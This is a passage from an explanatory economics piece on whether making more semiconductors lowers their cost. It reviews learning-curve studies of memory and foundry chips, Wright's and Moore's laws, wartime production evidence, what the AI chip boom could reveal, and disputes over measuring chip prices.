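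The estimates show that firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, so a country that subsidised its own chipmakers was also helping their foreign competitors. Many observers had expected knowledge to stay within countries, because engineers in Silicon Valley often moved between firms and Japan's state-owned telephone company passed memory designs and production methods to Japanese chipmakers. Japanese firms also learned no faster than others from a given amount of experience.

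Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how knowledge passed between firms. Firms may have shared some of it through deals such as joint ventures, rather than rivals gaining it for free. They also lacked data on individual plants. IBM's engineers reported that yield improvements spread quickly between the company's German and American plants, but another study of the Japanese industry found that much of the learning depended on conditions in a particular plant.

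### Firms that sell several generations at once

Most memory makers sold more than one generation of chips at a time. Of the 22 firms that made the 64K chip, 12 also made the generations immediately before and after it. Buyers could partly substitute one generation for another, so a firm that made more 64K chips also lowered the price of its own 256K chips. A firm that takes this into account has a reason to produce less, which changes the cost an economist would infer from its behaviour.

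Siebert's estimate of the learning rate for the 64K chip fell from 51% to 28% when he included this effect. In his later study of the 256K chip, *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (2010), including it raised the estimate from 12% to 21%. The results may differ because the first study estimated how strongly firms competed, while the second assumed Cournot competition.

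The results that include the effect are fairly close to Irwin and Klenow's estimates of 23% for the 64K chip and 20% for the 256K chip. But Siebert used the same kind of shipment and price data, and his estimates ranged from 12% to 51% depending on what he assumed about firms' behaviour. None of these studies measured cost directly, so their agreement on a rate near 20% partly reflects similar economic models.

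The study of the 64K chip also found that learning was faster early in a product's life. This fits the fact that savings from yield shrink as fewer chips are faulty. As many as 90% of the chips could be faulty early in production, but fewer than 10% later. A Wright's law curve fitted to a chip's first years would therefore overstate the savings from making more of it later.

Both studies found that, for a given amount of experience, higher current output raised the cost of making one more chip. A sudden increase in orders could therefore make chips more expensive to produce that quarter while adding to the experience that makes later chips cheaper.

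### Learning in contract-made chips

Memory firms mostly design and make their own products, while Nvidia and other AI chip designers buy wafers from foundries. Goldberg and colleagues studied such purchases, excluding memory, using 17,089 responses to an industry survey from 2004 to 2019. The survey covered about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for companies without fabs. It recorded each order's price and quantity, the wafers' technical features, and the foundry's country but not its name, so the study treats each country as one producer. Taiwan accounted for 56% of the wafers, and most of these probably came from TSMC.

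Its cost equation, with the February 2026 estimates filled in, is

cost = fixed effects × quality^0.24 × wages^0.11 × experience^(−0.36)

The fixed effects allow for lasting differences between countries and technologies, and for changes over time that affect everyone, such as the price of traded materials. Quality depends on features such as the number of masks and metal layers. Experience is

experience = 1 + own wafers of the same technology + 0.18 × own wafers of other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' wafers of the same technology

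A "technology" here means a combination of wafer size and line width. The exponent of −0.36 corresponds to a learning rate of 22%. A wafer made at home counts about seven times as much as one of the same technology made abroad. But the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many, so foreign production can contribute more in total.

The estimated learning rate depends on which kinds of experience the equation includes.

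| What counts as experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own wafers of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6 to 5.4% |
| Also own wafers of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3 to 18.1% |
| Also other countries' wafers of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4 to 27.9% |

All three rates describe the same prices, so the increase from 4.5% to 22.3% doesn't mean that costs fell five times as fast. Suppose a foundry has made 100 wafers with a new technology, makes another 100, and sees its cost fall by 10%. If only these wafers count, its experience has doubled and the learning rate is 10%. If 100 wafers from other sources also count, its experience has grown from 200 to 300 wafers, and the same fall in cost implies a learning rate of about 16%. A forecast that uses the 22% rate without the broad definition of experience will exaggerate the fall in cost.

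Evidence for learning across borders comes mainly from countries that adopted a technology late. When China began making 90 nm chips, it charged much less than Taiwan and Japan, and its prices then fell more slowly. China therefore looks like a slow learner if foreign experience is left out of the equation, but including it links part of the low starting price to what China learned from the leaders. Goldberg and colleagues found similar patterns in other countries and technologies. They allow for differences in wages and for steady subsidies, but can't rule out that the patterns reflect temporary subsidies that ended once a producer had become competitive.

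Better equipment may also explain the late adopters' low starting prices. Its effect appears in the equation as learning from abroad, even if the improvement came from a toolmaker's own research. The equation also has no separate term for a technology's age, so prices that fall because producers have paid off their machines could look like learning too.

The 22% result changes little under different models of competition. It is 22.9% if foundries compete by setting prices instead of quantities, and 22.1% if each ignores its own market share. But all these versions use the same estimates of demand, in which buyers switch readily between suppliers, so the implied markups are small. Even a foundry with the whole market for a technology would charge only about 17% more than its effective cost. TSMC's gross margin of 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 means it charged about three times its production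 cost, so the model describes today's market for leading chips poorly.

These are also prices per wafer, whereas the memory studies used prices per chip. The buyer of a wafer usually gains if more of its dies work, although some contracts require the foundry to replace wafers with a very low yield. If the price of a wafer falls by 22% while the yield rises from 60% to 80%, each working die becomes 41% cheaper. Wafer prices can therefore leave out much of the learning in a fab.

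The paper's conclusion has also changed. The 2024 version described learning as smaller than commonly believed, but the 2026 revision finds it in line with the industry's usual figures. The three rates in the table show how much such a conclusion can depend on the definition of experience.

### Does experience carry over to the next generation?

Irwin and Klenow tested whether making one generation of memory chips lowered the cost of making the next. They found a substantial effect in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. In the most recent generations, from 1M to 4M and from 4M to 16M, they found practically none. The entry of new firms supports this result, because entering would have been harder if success had required years of earlier production. Seven firms began making memory chips with the 64K generation, while five left the market.

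Goldberg and colleagues found clearer carry-over in contract-made chips, where each wafer of another technology adds as much experience as 0.18 of a wafer of the current one. This may be because a foundry makes many kinds of chip and can apply lessons from one to another. Memory makers also produced several generations at once, but each generation had its own production process and masks, so lessons from one may have been less useful for the next. The difference may also reflect changes in production methods, since the studies are more than a decade apart.

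But the difference between memory and logic can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also disagree about the same memory chip. For the 256K chip, Irwin and Klenow found no carry-over from the 64K generation. Siebert found that doubling a firm's output of 64K chips lowered its cost for the 256K chip by 12.7%, although experience from two generations back had no effect. Both used data from the market research firm Dataquest. To measure experience, Irwin and Klenow added the older chips to the newer ones at a reduced weight, while Siebert estimated a separate learning curve for the older chips.

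| Study | Chips | Effect of experience with other generations |
|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow | Memory, 1974–1992 | Substantial in two of seven cases |
| Siebert | 256K memory | 12.7% lower cost per doubling of the previous generation's output |
| Goldberg and colleagues | Contract-made chips other than memory, 2004–2019 | Each wafer counts as 0.18 of a current one |

The 0.18 figure covers all of a producer's other technologies, including newer ones, so it may partly reflect experience with an advanced process making an older one cheaper, not only what an old technology contributes to the next. The study also treats each country as a single producer, so some of the apparent carry-over within a company may be learning between neighbouring companies.

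Today's chip industry has few leading producers, but a shrinking number of firms is weak evidence that newcomers need experience from earlier generations to catch up. The cost of entry could also explain the decline. Siebert and Zulehner (2009), in *The impact of market demand and innovation on market structure*, found that the number of memory makers first rose and then fell from one generation to the next. Growing demand attracted firms at first, but the investment required for each new generation eventually grew faster than demand.

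### Will today's AI chips make later ones cheaper?

Suppose an AI boom increases the industry's cumulative output of a current chip by 20%. With a learning rate of 20%, that chip becomes about 6% cheaper to make. Memory generations in Irwin and Klenow's data lasted only three to five years, so the saving would soon disappear if experience did not carry over to the next chip. Any lower starting cost for the next chip would then have to come from research, better equipment or cheaper inputs.

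Some of the saving would last because experience carries over between technologies. If the boom left a leading foundry with 20% more cumulative output across all its technologies when it introduced a new node, the starting cost per wafer would be about 6% lower by Goldberg and colleagues' equation. This assumes that no one has made the new node yet, so all the foundry's relevant experience comes from other technologies. The advantage would shrink as the foundry gained experience with the new node, falling to about 3% once that experience equalled what older technologies would have contributed without the boom.

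For memory, Siebert's estimate implies that 20% more output of one generation lowers the cost of the next by 3–4%, while most of Irwin and Klenow's results imply a saving close to zero. This uncertainty matters for AI because HBM accounts for about two-thirds of leading chip designers' component spending. HBM also requires stacking and packaging, which the older memory chips did not. Experience with those steps might carry over to the next generation even if experience with a particular memory die does not, but none of these studies measured this.

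The first foundry to reach a new node would gain little from learning from rivals, because none of them has experience with it yet. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, so its costs depend mainly on its own learning, its suppliers and its research. Firms that adopt the node later have more to gain from the first foundry's experience. Their learning could give AI companies more suppliers to choose from, even if it did not lower TSMC's costs. But Goldberg and colleagues point out that such learning depends on cooperation, and that firms can deny others access to their most advanced technology.

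A foundry may also keep its advantage from one generation of chips to the next for reasons other than the number of chips it has made. Siebert and Zulehner found that a memory maker's own productivity mattered more for its survival than entering a new generation early and starting to learn first. They link that productivity to investments in management, organisation and the ability to absorb new technology. If these capabilities, rather than production volume, carry the advantage over, an AI boom will lower the cost of future chips only to the extent that chipmakers use the money to improve them.

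## Does making more chips cause costs to fall?

Making more of a product probably lowers its cost, but by less than a simple experience curve suggests. The best evidence comes from American factories in the Second World War, where experience accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs and steady improvement over time for the rest. Long-run chip data can't separate the two effects, because output has grown so regularly that experience and the passage of time predict almost the same prices.

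### The transistor curve

Walden Rhines, former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, has made the strongest case that experience lowers costs. On SemiWiki, he plots revenue per transistor against the total number of transistors ever made, from 1954 to 2019. Adjusted for inflation, the data fall close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, even though the industry moved from single germanium transistors to silicon chips holding billions of them. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, Rhines extends the line back to vacuum tubes and mechanical switches. He calls Moore's law a special case of the learning curve, which he considers "as near a law of nature as exists" in manufacturing.

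Based on the curve, Rhines expects the yearly fall in cost to slow down, because each doubling of the total number of transistors takes longer as the total becomes very large. Moore's law does not predict this slowdown. Rhines treats departures from the curve as temporary. Memory prices rose above it during the shortage of 2016 to 2018, and he expected them to fall below it later by a similar amount.

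In 2019 revenue per transistor was falling by about 32% a year, but this average mostly reflects memory. Rhines reports that memory's share of all transistors and memory bits produced grew from 50% to 99.6% in about 20 years. The price of a transistor in a processor was falling more slowly.

The transistor curve is also much steeper than the curves for individual chipmakers. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, the price of a transistor fell by about 45% with each doubling of cumulative output, while most studies of chipmakers found declines near 20%. Much of the difference probably comes from counting transistors instead of chips or wafers.

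Suppose fabs process the same number of wafers every year at the same cost, while research doubles the number of transistors on each wafer every two years. The cost of a transistor then halves every two years, and the total number ever made soon doubles every two years. Plotting the cost against that total gives a learning rate of 50%, although experience has contributed nothing. Real fabs do learn from experience, but the plot for transistors would show a straight line even if they did not.

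### Why experience and time look alike

The political scientist Devendra Sahal explained the general problem in 1979. Suppose that cumulative output X starts at X₀ and grows exponentially at a rate g, so that X = X₀ × e^(gt) after t years. Putting this into Wright's law, cost = a × X^(−b), gives

cost = a × X₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

The first two terms are constants, so cost falls at the steady rate b × g. This is Moore's law in its cost form.

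The derivation also works in reverse. If cost falls at a steady rate m for reasons unrelated to production, and output grows at a steady rate g, a plot of cost against cumulative output is a straight line with b = m / g. An analyst would see an experience curve even though experience had not lowered the cost.

Transistors fit this pattern closely. In Lafond and colleagues' data, cumulative output grew 79% a year and cost fell 39% a year, equivalent to continuous rates of 0.582 and 0.498. Dividing the continuous rate for cost by the one for output gives b = 0.86, and fitting Wright's law directly gives 0.85. For DRAM, the two methods give 0.70 and 0.68.

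The two laws predict different costs only when output growth changes. The table starts with an industry that has made 100 units in total, 50 of them in the past year, and has been doubling its output every year. Its learning rate is 20%, so its costs have been falling by 20% a year, and its unit cost is now 100. Moore's law projects the same 20% annual fall whatever happens to output.

| Annual output over the next five years | Cumulative output | Unit cost under Wright's law | Unit cost under Moore's law |
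|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50 | 350 | 67 | 33 |
| Keeps doubling | 3,200 | 33 | 33 |
| Triples every year | 18,250 | 19 | 33 |

If output keeps doubling, even perfectly precise cost data can't show which law is correct. Small fluctuations in output don't help much either, because cumulative output smooths them out.

Quantities other than production also give a straight line. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, a study of 28 technological fields, found that Sahal's relationship also holds when patents or revenue replace cumulative output. Research effort has grown too. According to The Roots of Progress, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that sustaining Moore's law takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in 1971. Plotting transistor prices against any one of these quantities can make it look like the cause of the fall in prices.

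### Testing the laws on past data

Researchers have compared the laws by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to a past year and forecasting the years that followed. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times larger than the differences between formulas.

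One of the six formulas, Goddard's law, relates cost to annual output alone, as if economies of scale were the only cause. It did worse than the others over short periods, which suggests that past production matters as well as current scale. The gap was small, however, and few of the technologies had experienced a large drop in annual output, which would have been the best test. Another formula, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined cumulative output with a time trend. It fitted past data well, but output and time rose so closely together that it couldn't reliably separate their effects. Its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

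Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2017 with 51 technologies and a method that forecasts changes in cost from the latest observation. Wright's law was again slightly more accurate, but its forecasts used the industry's actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. For transistors, the typical yearly change that Wright's law left unexplained was 0.226 in logarithmic terms, compared with 0.240 for Moore's law. For DRAM the figures were 0.380 and 0.383, so knowing the output hardly helped.

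Both laws leave a lot of uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it follows a trend but each year's shock permanently shifts the starting point for the next. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the variance of the error after T years grows roughly in proportion to

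T + T² / m

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate, and the second from errors in the estimated trend, which matter more the further ahead the forecast goes. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version implied, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to affect the following year too.

The full version of the formula, applied to the 38 years of transistor prices, gives a typical forecast error of a factor of 1.3 after one year, 2.1 after five and 3.2 after ten. If the historical trend had continued, the central forecast would have been a 150-fold fall in price over ten years, with about a two-thirds chance of a fall between 47-fold and 470-fold.

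A boom makes forecasts based on Wright's law less certain. Lafond and colleagues show that the second term then becomes

(T² / m) × G² / (g² + v)

Here g is the average past growth rate of cumulative output, v is the variance of that rate, and G is the future growth rate. If past growth was steady, v is close to zero, and doubling the growth rate from g to 2g makes this term four times as large. In a five-year forecast based on ten yearly changes, that would double the variance of the error. Variable past growth reduces the error because it makes it easier to measure how output affects cost.

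These tests also over-represent technologies that became cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. Much of the data also comes from published experience curves, which are more likely to describe products whose costs fell. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) found that the construction cost of American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose until 1990. Pollution controls explain part of the increase, so the later plants were partly a different product. Still, experience did not keep lowering the cost of a plant that met the requirements of its time.

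### Nordhaus's criticism

Nordhaus (2014) argued in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that fitted learning rates are usually too high. Costs also fall for reasons outside the industry, such as better materials or discoveries made elsewhere. When prices fall as a result, customers buy more, so lower costs raise output. An experience curve counts the whole relationship as the effect of output on cost.

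His model has two equations:

fall in cost = s + b × growth in output

growth in output = d + e × fall in cost

Here s is the progress that would happen anyway, and b is the true effect of experience. The growth in demand at unchanged prices is d, and e is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The model assumes that price equals cost and that cumulative output grows as fast as annual output. Solving the two equations gives the exponent that an analyst would find by fitting Wright's law:

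fitted exponent = (s + b × d) / (d + e × s)

Suppose that experience has no effect (b = 0), outside progress lowers costs by 10% a year, demand grows by 10% a year at unchanged prices, and e is 1.5. Output then grows by 10% plus 15%, or 25% a year. The fitted exponent is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4, which implies a learning rate of 24%. A forecaster using this rate would expect a doubling of cumulative output to lower costs by almost a quarter, but the doubling would have no effect on costs. If the true learning rate were 10%, the fitted rate would be 27%.

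The formula also shows that buyers' response to price can't cause the error by itself. Without outside progress (s = 0), the fitted exponent equals b, however strongly buyers respond. With outside progress, the fitted rate is too high unless lower prices raise sales enough to offset the error.

Researchers can add a time trend to the equation to account for outside progress, but time and cumulative output usually rise together so closely that the estimates become unstable. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reports that some of Nordhaus's estimated exponents changed more than tenfold when he added the trend.

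*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, a 2016 simulation study, offers a more radical alternative to learning as an explanation for improvement. In its model, how fast a technology improves depends at least partly on how its components interact and how its performance changes with size, while the level of effort has little influence. Chips are a plausible example, since more transistors fit on each wafer when they are smaller. But someone has to develop and pay for each smaller process, so the model is weak evidence that chips would keep improving as fast with much less money.

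Data on individual firms partly support the experience curve. Two chipmakers can have very different amounts of experience in the same year, which makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from that of time. In Irwin and Klenow's study of memory makers, adding a time trend barely lowered the average learning rate. This is evidence that experience lowers costs within a generation of chips. It does not justify attributing the whole 45% rate for transistors to experience, because that rate also includes the effect of decades of research into new processes.

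Production can also cause costs to fall even if workers and engineers learn little from it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a study of a chemical company in which the products whose costs were most closely linked to experience were also the ones with their own research projects. If the company paid for that research because it expected sales, higher demand did lower costs. A spending boom could have the same effect, but its size would depend on how firms responded to the demand, so a fixed learning rate would predict it poorly.

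### A test from the Second World War

The ideal test of whether higher production lowers costs would be to make some industries produce much more for reasons unrelated to price. The Second World War came close to this. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and a review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". The War Production Board's three criteria for placing contracts in March 1942 put speed of delivery first and did not include price.

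Wartime production surged, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative output didn't follow a steady exponential path. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously. By contrast, Mishina found that productivity on the B-17 bomber stopped improving once Boeing cut production. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that the B-17 result does not hold across their data.

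They used three datasets: monthly labour hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles; an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products; and price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. For each dataset, they estimated how much of the change in cost was associated with cumulative output and how much with time. The learning rates in the table are calculated from the exponents they estimated.

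| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall in cost due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Averaged over the three, experience and time contributed about equally. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, also concludes that the two were about equally important. Once the equations included both, the current rate of production had almost no effect, so economies of scale don't explain the result.

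The learning rates for total cost are much lower than the traditional 20%. Labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as the other two measures, partly because most of the labour data came from the rapidly improving aircraft industry. New machinery may also have replaced some of the labour, in which case the fall in hours exaggerates the saving, because machinery adds to total cost.

The split is less certain than the averages suggest. Time and experience were still fairly closely correlated, at 59 to 86%, although the correlations in earlier studies of the chemical industry were above 90%. The effect of experience on contract prices narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It disappeared when each branch was allowed its own time trend, although the margin of error was wide. The result for labour hours remained after the same change. The estimates also depend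 on assumptions about how much experience firms had before the war, but the share due to time stayed below about 70% under plausible assumptions.

"Experience" in this study includes anything that grew with a product's cumulative output, such as research or investment in machinery. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had no monthly data on research for each product, so their result supports the claim that a surge in demand lowers costs but does not show that repeated production was the reason.

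### How far the wartime result applies to chips

Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design. Boeing settled the basic design of the B-17 after building 134 of 6,981 aircraft, and later changes were small. The closest equivalent in the chip industry is a single generation of chip made on one process, where engineers raise the yield and get more wafers out of the same machines. The wartime evidence makes it more likely that extra orders lower the cost of such a chip.

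The wartime evidence is much weaker for new generations of chips than for increased production of an existing design. Making more B-17s could not turn them into better aircraft, and the fall in transistor prices since the 1950s has depended on a long series of new processes. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer acknowledge that many modern experience curves cover successive designs, which limits how far their result applies. The war was also too short to show whether higher demand for chips would eventually pay for better processes.

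The sources of savings also differ. Wartime producers could save a lot of labour, while a modern fab spends much of its money on machines. But costs fell in wartime factories even though they ran close to full capacity, as leading chip fabs do during an AI boom. A shortage of capacity therefore doesn't prevent learning.

If the wartime split applied to transistors, so that half of the historical fall in price would have happened anyway, the exponent would drop from 0.85 to about 0.42 and the learning rate from 45% to about 25%. This is only an illustration, since there is no reason to expect the same split for chips. The calculation also still counts transistors, so some of the remaining 25% would reflect research that put more of them on each wafer.

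### What the AI boom could reveal

The AI boom could provide a similar test, because demand in some parts of the chip industry has suddenly grown much faster. Buyers want AI chips mainly because AI models have become more useful, which has little to do with how cheaply a fab can process a wafer. But this demand depends more on cost than wartime demand did, since a company can buy more chips when each dollar buys more computing.

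The acceleration in output is easiest to see in high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and leading-edge processors. It would be largely hidden in a count of all the world's transistors, because ordinary memory makes up so much of the total. If Wright's law describes cause and effect, production costs should fall faster than their earlier trends for the parts whose output has accelerated, whereas if Moore's law is closer to the truth, those costs should keep falling at the old pace.

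Even a large effect would be hard to detect in a single series of costs. Suppose the boom shortens the time it takes cumulative output to double from two years to one. With a learning rate of 20%, cost would then fall by 20% a year instead of 11%. If yearly shocks were as large as they have been for transistors, the gap between the two paths would take about 18 years to exceed two standard deviations. If the shocks were half that size, it would take about five years. Uncertainty about the old trend would make the wait longer.

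Researchers could get an earlier answer by comparing several products, such as packaging methods that AI chips use heavily and similar methods that AI chips rarely use. They would need figures for production costs, because selling prices since 2023 also reflect shortages and markups. They would also have to account for AI orders taking engineers and equipment away from the other products.

The effects on cost should arrive at different times. Yields on an existing process can improve within months. New chip designs and fabs take much longer, and new processes such as TSMC's A14 take longer still. Extra research that began with the boom may therefore have little effect on costs before the end of the decade. A study that ended in 2026 would include most of the disruption from rapid expansion but very little of the benefit from new processes.

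A fall in orders would also help show why costs had fallen. If AI companies cut their purchases and the cost of processing a wafer rose back towards its old level, much of the earlier saving would have come from keeping fabs full. If yields stayed high and machine hours per wafer stayed low, the saving would have come from experience or research, as it seems to have done for Ford's armoured car.

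## How did computing become cheaper before the AI boom?

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, the price of memory chips and processors of a given quality fell by about 30% a year. In the late 1990s, prices fell by more than 60% a year, but by the mid-2010s the decline had slowed sharply. New generations of manufacturing equipment produced most of the long-run fall. Competition, profit margins and demand made prices fall faster or slower than costs, sometimes for several years.

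### Moore's cost curves

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, plotted the cost per component against the number of components on a chip, with separate curves for different years. Each curve fell at first because more components shared the cost of packaging, which was the main cost at the time. A $10 package adds $1 to the cost of each of ten components but only 10 cents to each of a hundred. The curve then rose because larger circuits had lower yields, and beyond a certain size the losses outweighed the saving on packaging. Moore recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech* that in 1962 the cost per component was lowest at about ten components per chip.

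As manufacturing improved, the lowest point of the curve moved down and towards larger circuits. Moore's yearly doubling described the number of components at this lowest point, not the largest number possible on a chip. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, notes that Moore also expected the cost per component to fall by 37% a year, reaching a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. Moore thought manufacturers could build a circuit with 65,000 components without making the components smaller.

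Chipmakers also made the components smaller. Moore calculated in 1975 that the number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1960. Finer features contributed a factor of 32, larger chips a factor of 20, and "cleverness" in using the space a factor of about 100. He expected little more from cleverness, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years.

### Why smaller transistors cost less

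By 1975 processing the wafer cost far more than packaging the chip. The cost of a transistor therefore depended mainly on how much silicon it occupied:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of working silicon × area per transistor

Each new manufacturing node made the smallest features about 30% shorter, which halved the area of a transistor, since 0.7 squared is about 0.5. Processing a given area of wafer became more expensive, but larger wafers and higher yields roughly offset the increase, so the cost per transistor roughly halved with each node. New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, which means the cost fell by about 21% a year.

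Prices fell faster than this, partly because engineers kept finding ways to pack circuits more tightly. Each new generation of DRAM chips stored four times as much as the one before. With transistors half the size, the chip should have doubled in area, but Flamm found that it grew only about 1.4-fold. The cost of storing one bit therefore fell by 65% every three years, or about 30% a year, which matches the average fall in DRAM prices from 1974 to 1995.

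### Measuring the price of a changing product

The price of a chip is hard to follow over time because makers keep replacing it with a better one. Suppose a processor sells for $200, and a year later a new one that is twice as fast also sells for $200. The average price hasn't changed, but each unit of performance costs half as much, so a quality-adjusted price index should fall by 50%.

Statistical agencies often use a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same model from one period to the next. If the maker cuts the price of an old processor from $200 to $100 when a new one arrives, the index correctly falls by 50%. If the old processor stays at $200 until it disappears from the market, the index doesn't fall. A hedonic index can deal with this case by using a regression to estimate how features such as speed and on-chip memory affect the price, and then how the price of a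 fixed set of features changes over time. The result depends on which features the economist includes.

The table shows average yearly falls in quality-adjusted prices. The figures up to 1994 come from Flamm's 2004 study and the later ones from *Measuring Moore's Law*, also by Flamm. Where several memory indexes cover the same period, the table gives their range. The processor figures from 1995 onwards are official US ones.

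| Period | Memory chips | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1985 | 40% | 38% |
| 1985–1994 | 20% | 27% |
| 1995–1999 | 33 to 46% | 50% |
| 1999–2005 | 24 to 32% | 48% |
| 2005–2011 | 27 to 38% | 38% until late 2007, then 11% |
| 2011–2016 | between a 2% rise and a 14% fall | 3% (until early 2015) |

Official prices for desktops and laptops fell by as much as 40% a year in the late 1990s, but by the mid-2010s they were mostly falling by 10 to 20% a year.

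### The fast declines of the 1990s

In the mid-1990s, new chip manufacturing nodes began to arrive every two years instead of every three. Halving the area of a transistor every two years lowers its cost by 29% a year, or by 41% if engineers also keep packing memory chips more tightly. But prices fell even faster, by 64% a year for DRAM from late 1995 to late 1998 and by 62% a year for Intel's processors from late 1995 to late 1999. Flamm concluded that much of this was temporary, and listed swings in demand and stronger competition among the likely causes.

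Memory prices before the crash support this explanation. They fell by only 12% a year from 1991 to 1995, because trade disputes and a surge in demand for personal computers kept them high. From 1991 to 1998 they fell by an average of about 38% a year, close to the rate expected from the technology alone.

Processor prices fell too fast throughout the period for the same explanation to work. One reason is that Intel was catching up with the memory makers, which in 1991 were using new nodes as much as three years before Intel, and it closed the gap in 1997. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on processors also fell substantially, which lowered prices without making the chips cheaper to produce.

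Lower markups are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If costs had fallen by 41% a year and prices by 62%, the ratio of price to cost would have dropped by more than four-fifths in four years. Some of the extra fall in prices probably came from faster chips, since a quality-adjusted index counts higher speed as a lower price.

### Progress through new equipment

*A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (Pillai, 2013) measured progress by processor performance instead of price, so that changes in competition would not look like better technology. Intel's processor performance grew by 28% a year from 1971 to 1989, 50% from 1990 to 2000, and 23% from 2001 to 2008.

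In Pillai's model, a chipmaker can always raise performance by adding transistors. With its existing equipment this makes the die larger and lowers the yield, so the cost rises steeply. With newer equipment, it can fit more transistors into the same area at about the same cost, and the smaller transistors also switch faster. Performance is then proportional to

(1 / transistor length)^(1 + 2α)

where α measures how well the design turns extra transistors into performance. Pillai estimated α at 0.78 for the 1990s and 0.14 for the years after 2000. Making transistors 30% shorter therefore multiplied performance by about 2.5 in the 1990s, but by only about 1.6 afterwards.

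Equipment makers were mostly responsible for the faster progress of the 1990s. Intel moved to a new generation of equipment every 4.35 years on average before 1990, and about every two years after that. The equipment kept improving at nearly the same pace after 2000, so Pillai attributes the slowdown to chip design. Intel's Pentium 4 processors produced too much heat to keep getting faster in the old way. Designers turned to chips with several processor cores, but the extra cores help only when programmers can divide the work between them.

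Pillai's estimates rest on only fourteen generations of equipment, and the model doesn't explain why new generations began to arrive faster. One possible reason is SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers that helped set a shared timetable for new manufacturing technology in the 1990s. Competition from Korean and Taiwanese firms was also growing. Flamm thought it might be impossible to tell how much the coordination had contributed.

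### Slower costs or higher margins?

Manufacturing costs also began to fall more slowly. Chipmakers had expected to move to 450 mm wafers around 2012, which would have lowered the cost of processing each square centimetre, but they never made the move. By Intel's figures, this cost rose about 2.5-fold between its 2002 and 2014 nodes. By the time the two-year cycle ended in 2014, the benefit of moving to a new node had become uncertain for some chip designers.

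Intel's published costs make it hard to say how large the slowdown was. In 2012 the company told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by 30% a year between its 2004 and 2006 nodes. In 2015 it put the fall between the same two nodes at 16% a year. *Measuring Moore's Law* suggests that Intel had switched from measuring the transistor density of real chips to using a theoretical density.

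In both versions, the cost per transistor still fell much faster than official processor prices. It fell by 13% a year in one version and 18% in the other between the 2010 and 2012 nodes, whereas official processor prices fell by only 3% a year from late 2011 to early 2015. Higher margins could explain part of the difference. Intel began a determined effort to raise its margins around 2010, when its main rival, AMD, had become much weaker. The official index may also have been wrong.

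### The dispute over the official index

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, estimated that quality-adjusted processor prices fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official index fell by 8% a year. The two measures had agreed closely until 2004, but in the mid-2000s Intel largely stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips. A matched-model index, which tracks the price of each chip model over time, would then miss most of the improvement. Byrne and colleagues suspected that Intel was giving large customers unpublished discounts on older chips, so they based their index on newly introduced ones and measured quality by performance on a standard set of test programs.

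Flamm disagreed. Intel was still changing its list prices, and on some price lists in 2008 and 2009 it changed more than a third of the prices of existing desktop processors. To test for hidden discounts, Flamm compared list prices with online retail prices for 163 Intel processors from 2000 to 2010. If discounts on older chips had grown after 2006, retail prices should have fallen further below list prices as the chips aged, but Flamm found no such change. This evidence is useful but indirect, because Intel's contracts with large computer makers were secret.

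The choice of quality measure had a larger effect. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the official index, got a result similar to that of Byrne and colleagues when they used test scores alone. When they added features such as core count and the amount of on-chip memory, they estimated a much smaller fall in price. Flamm argues that these features belong in the regression because they affect the cost of making a chip as well as its performance.

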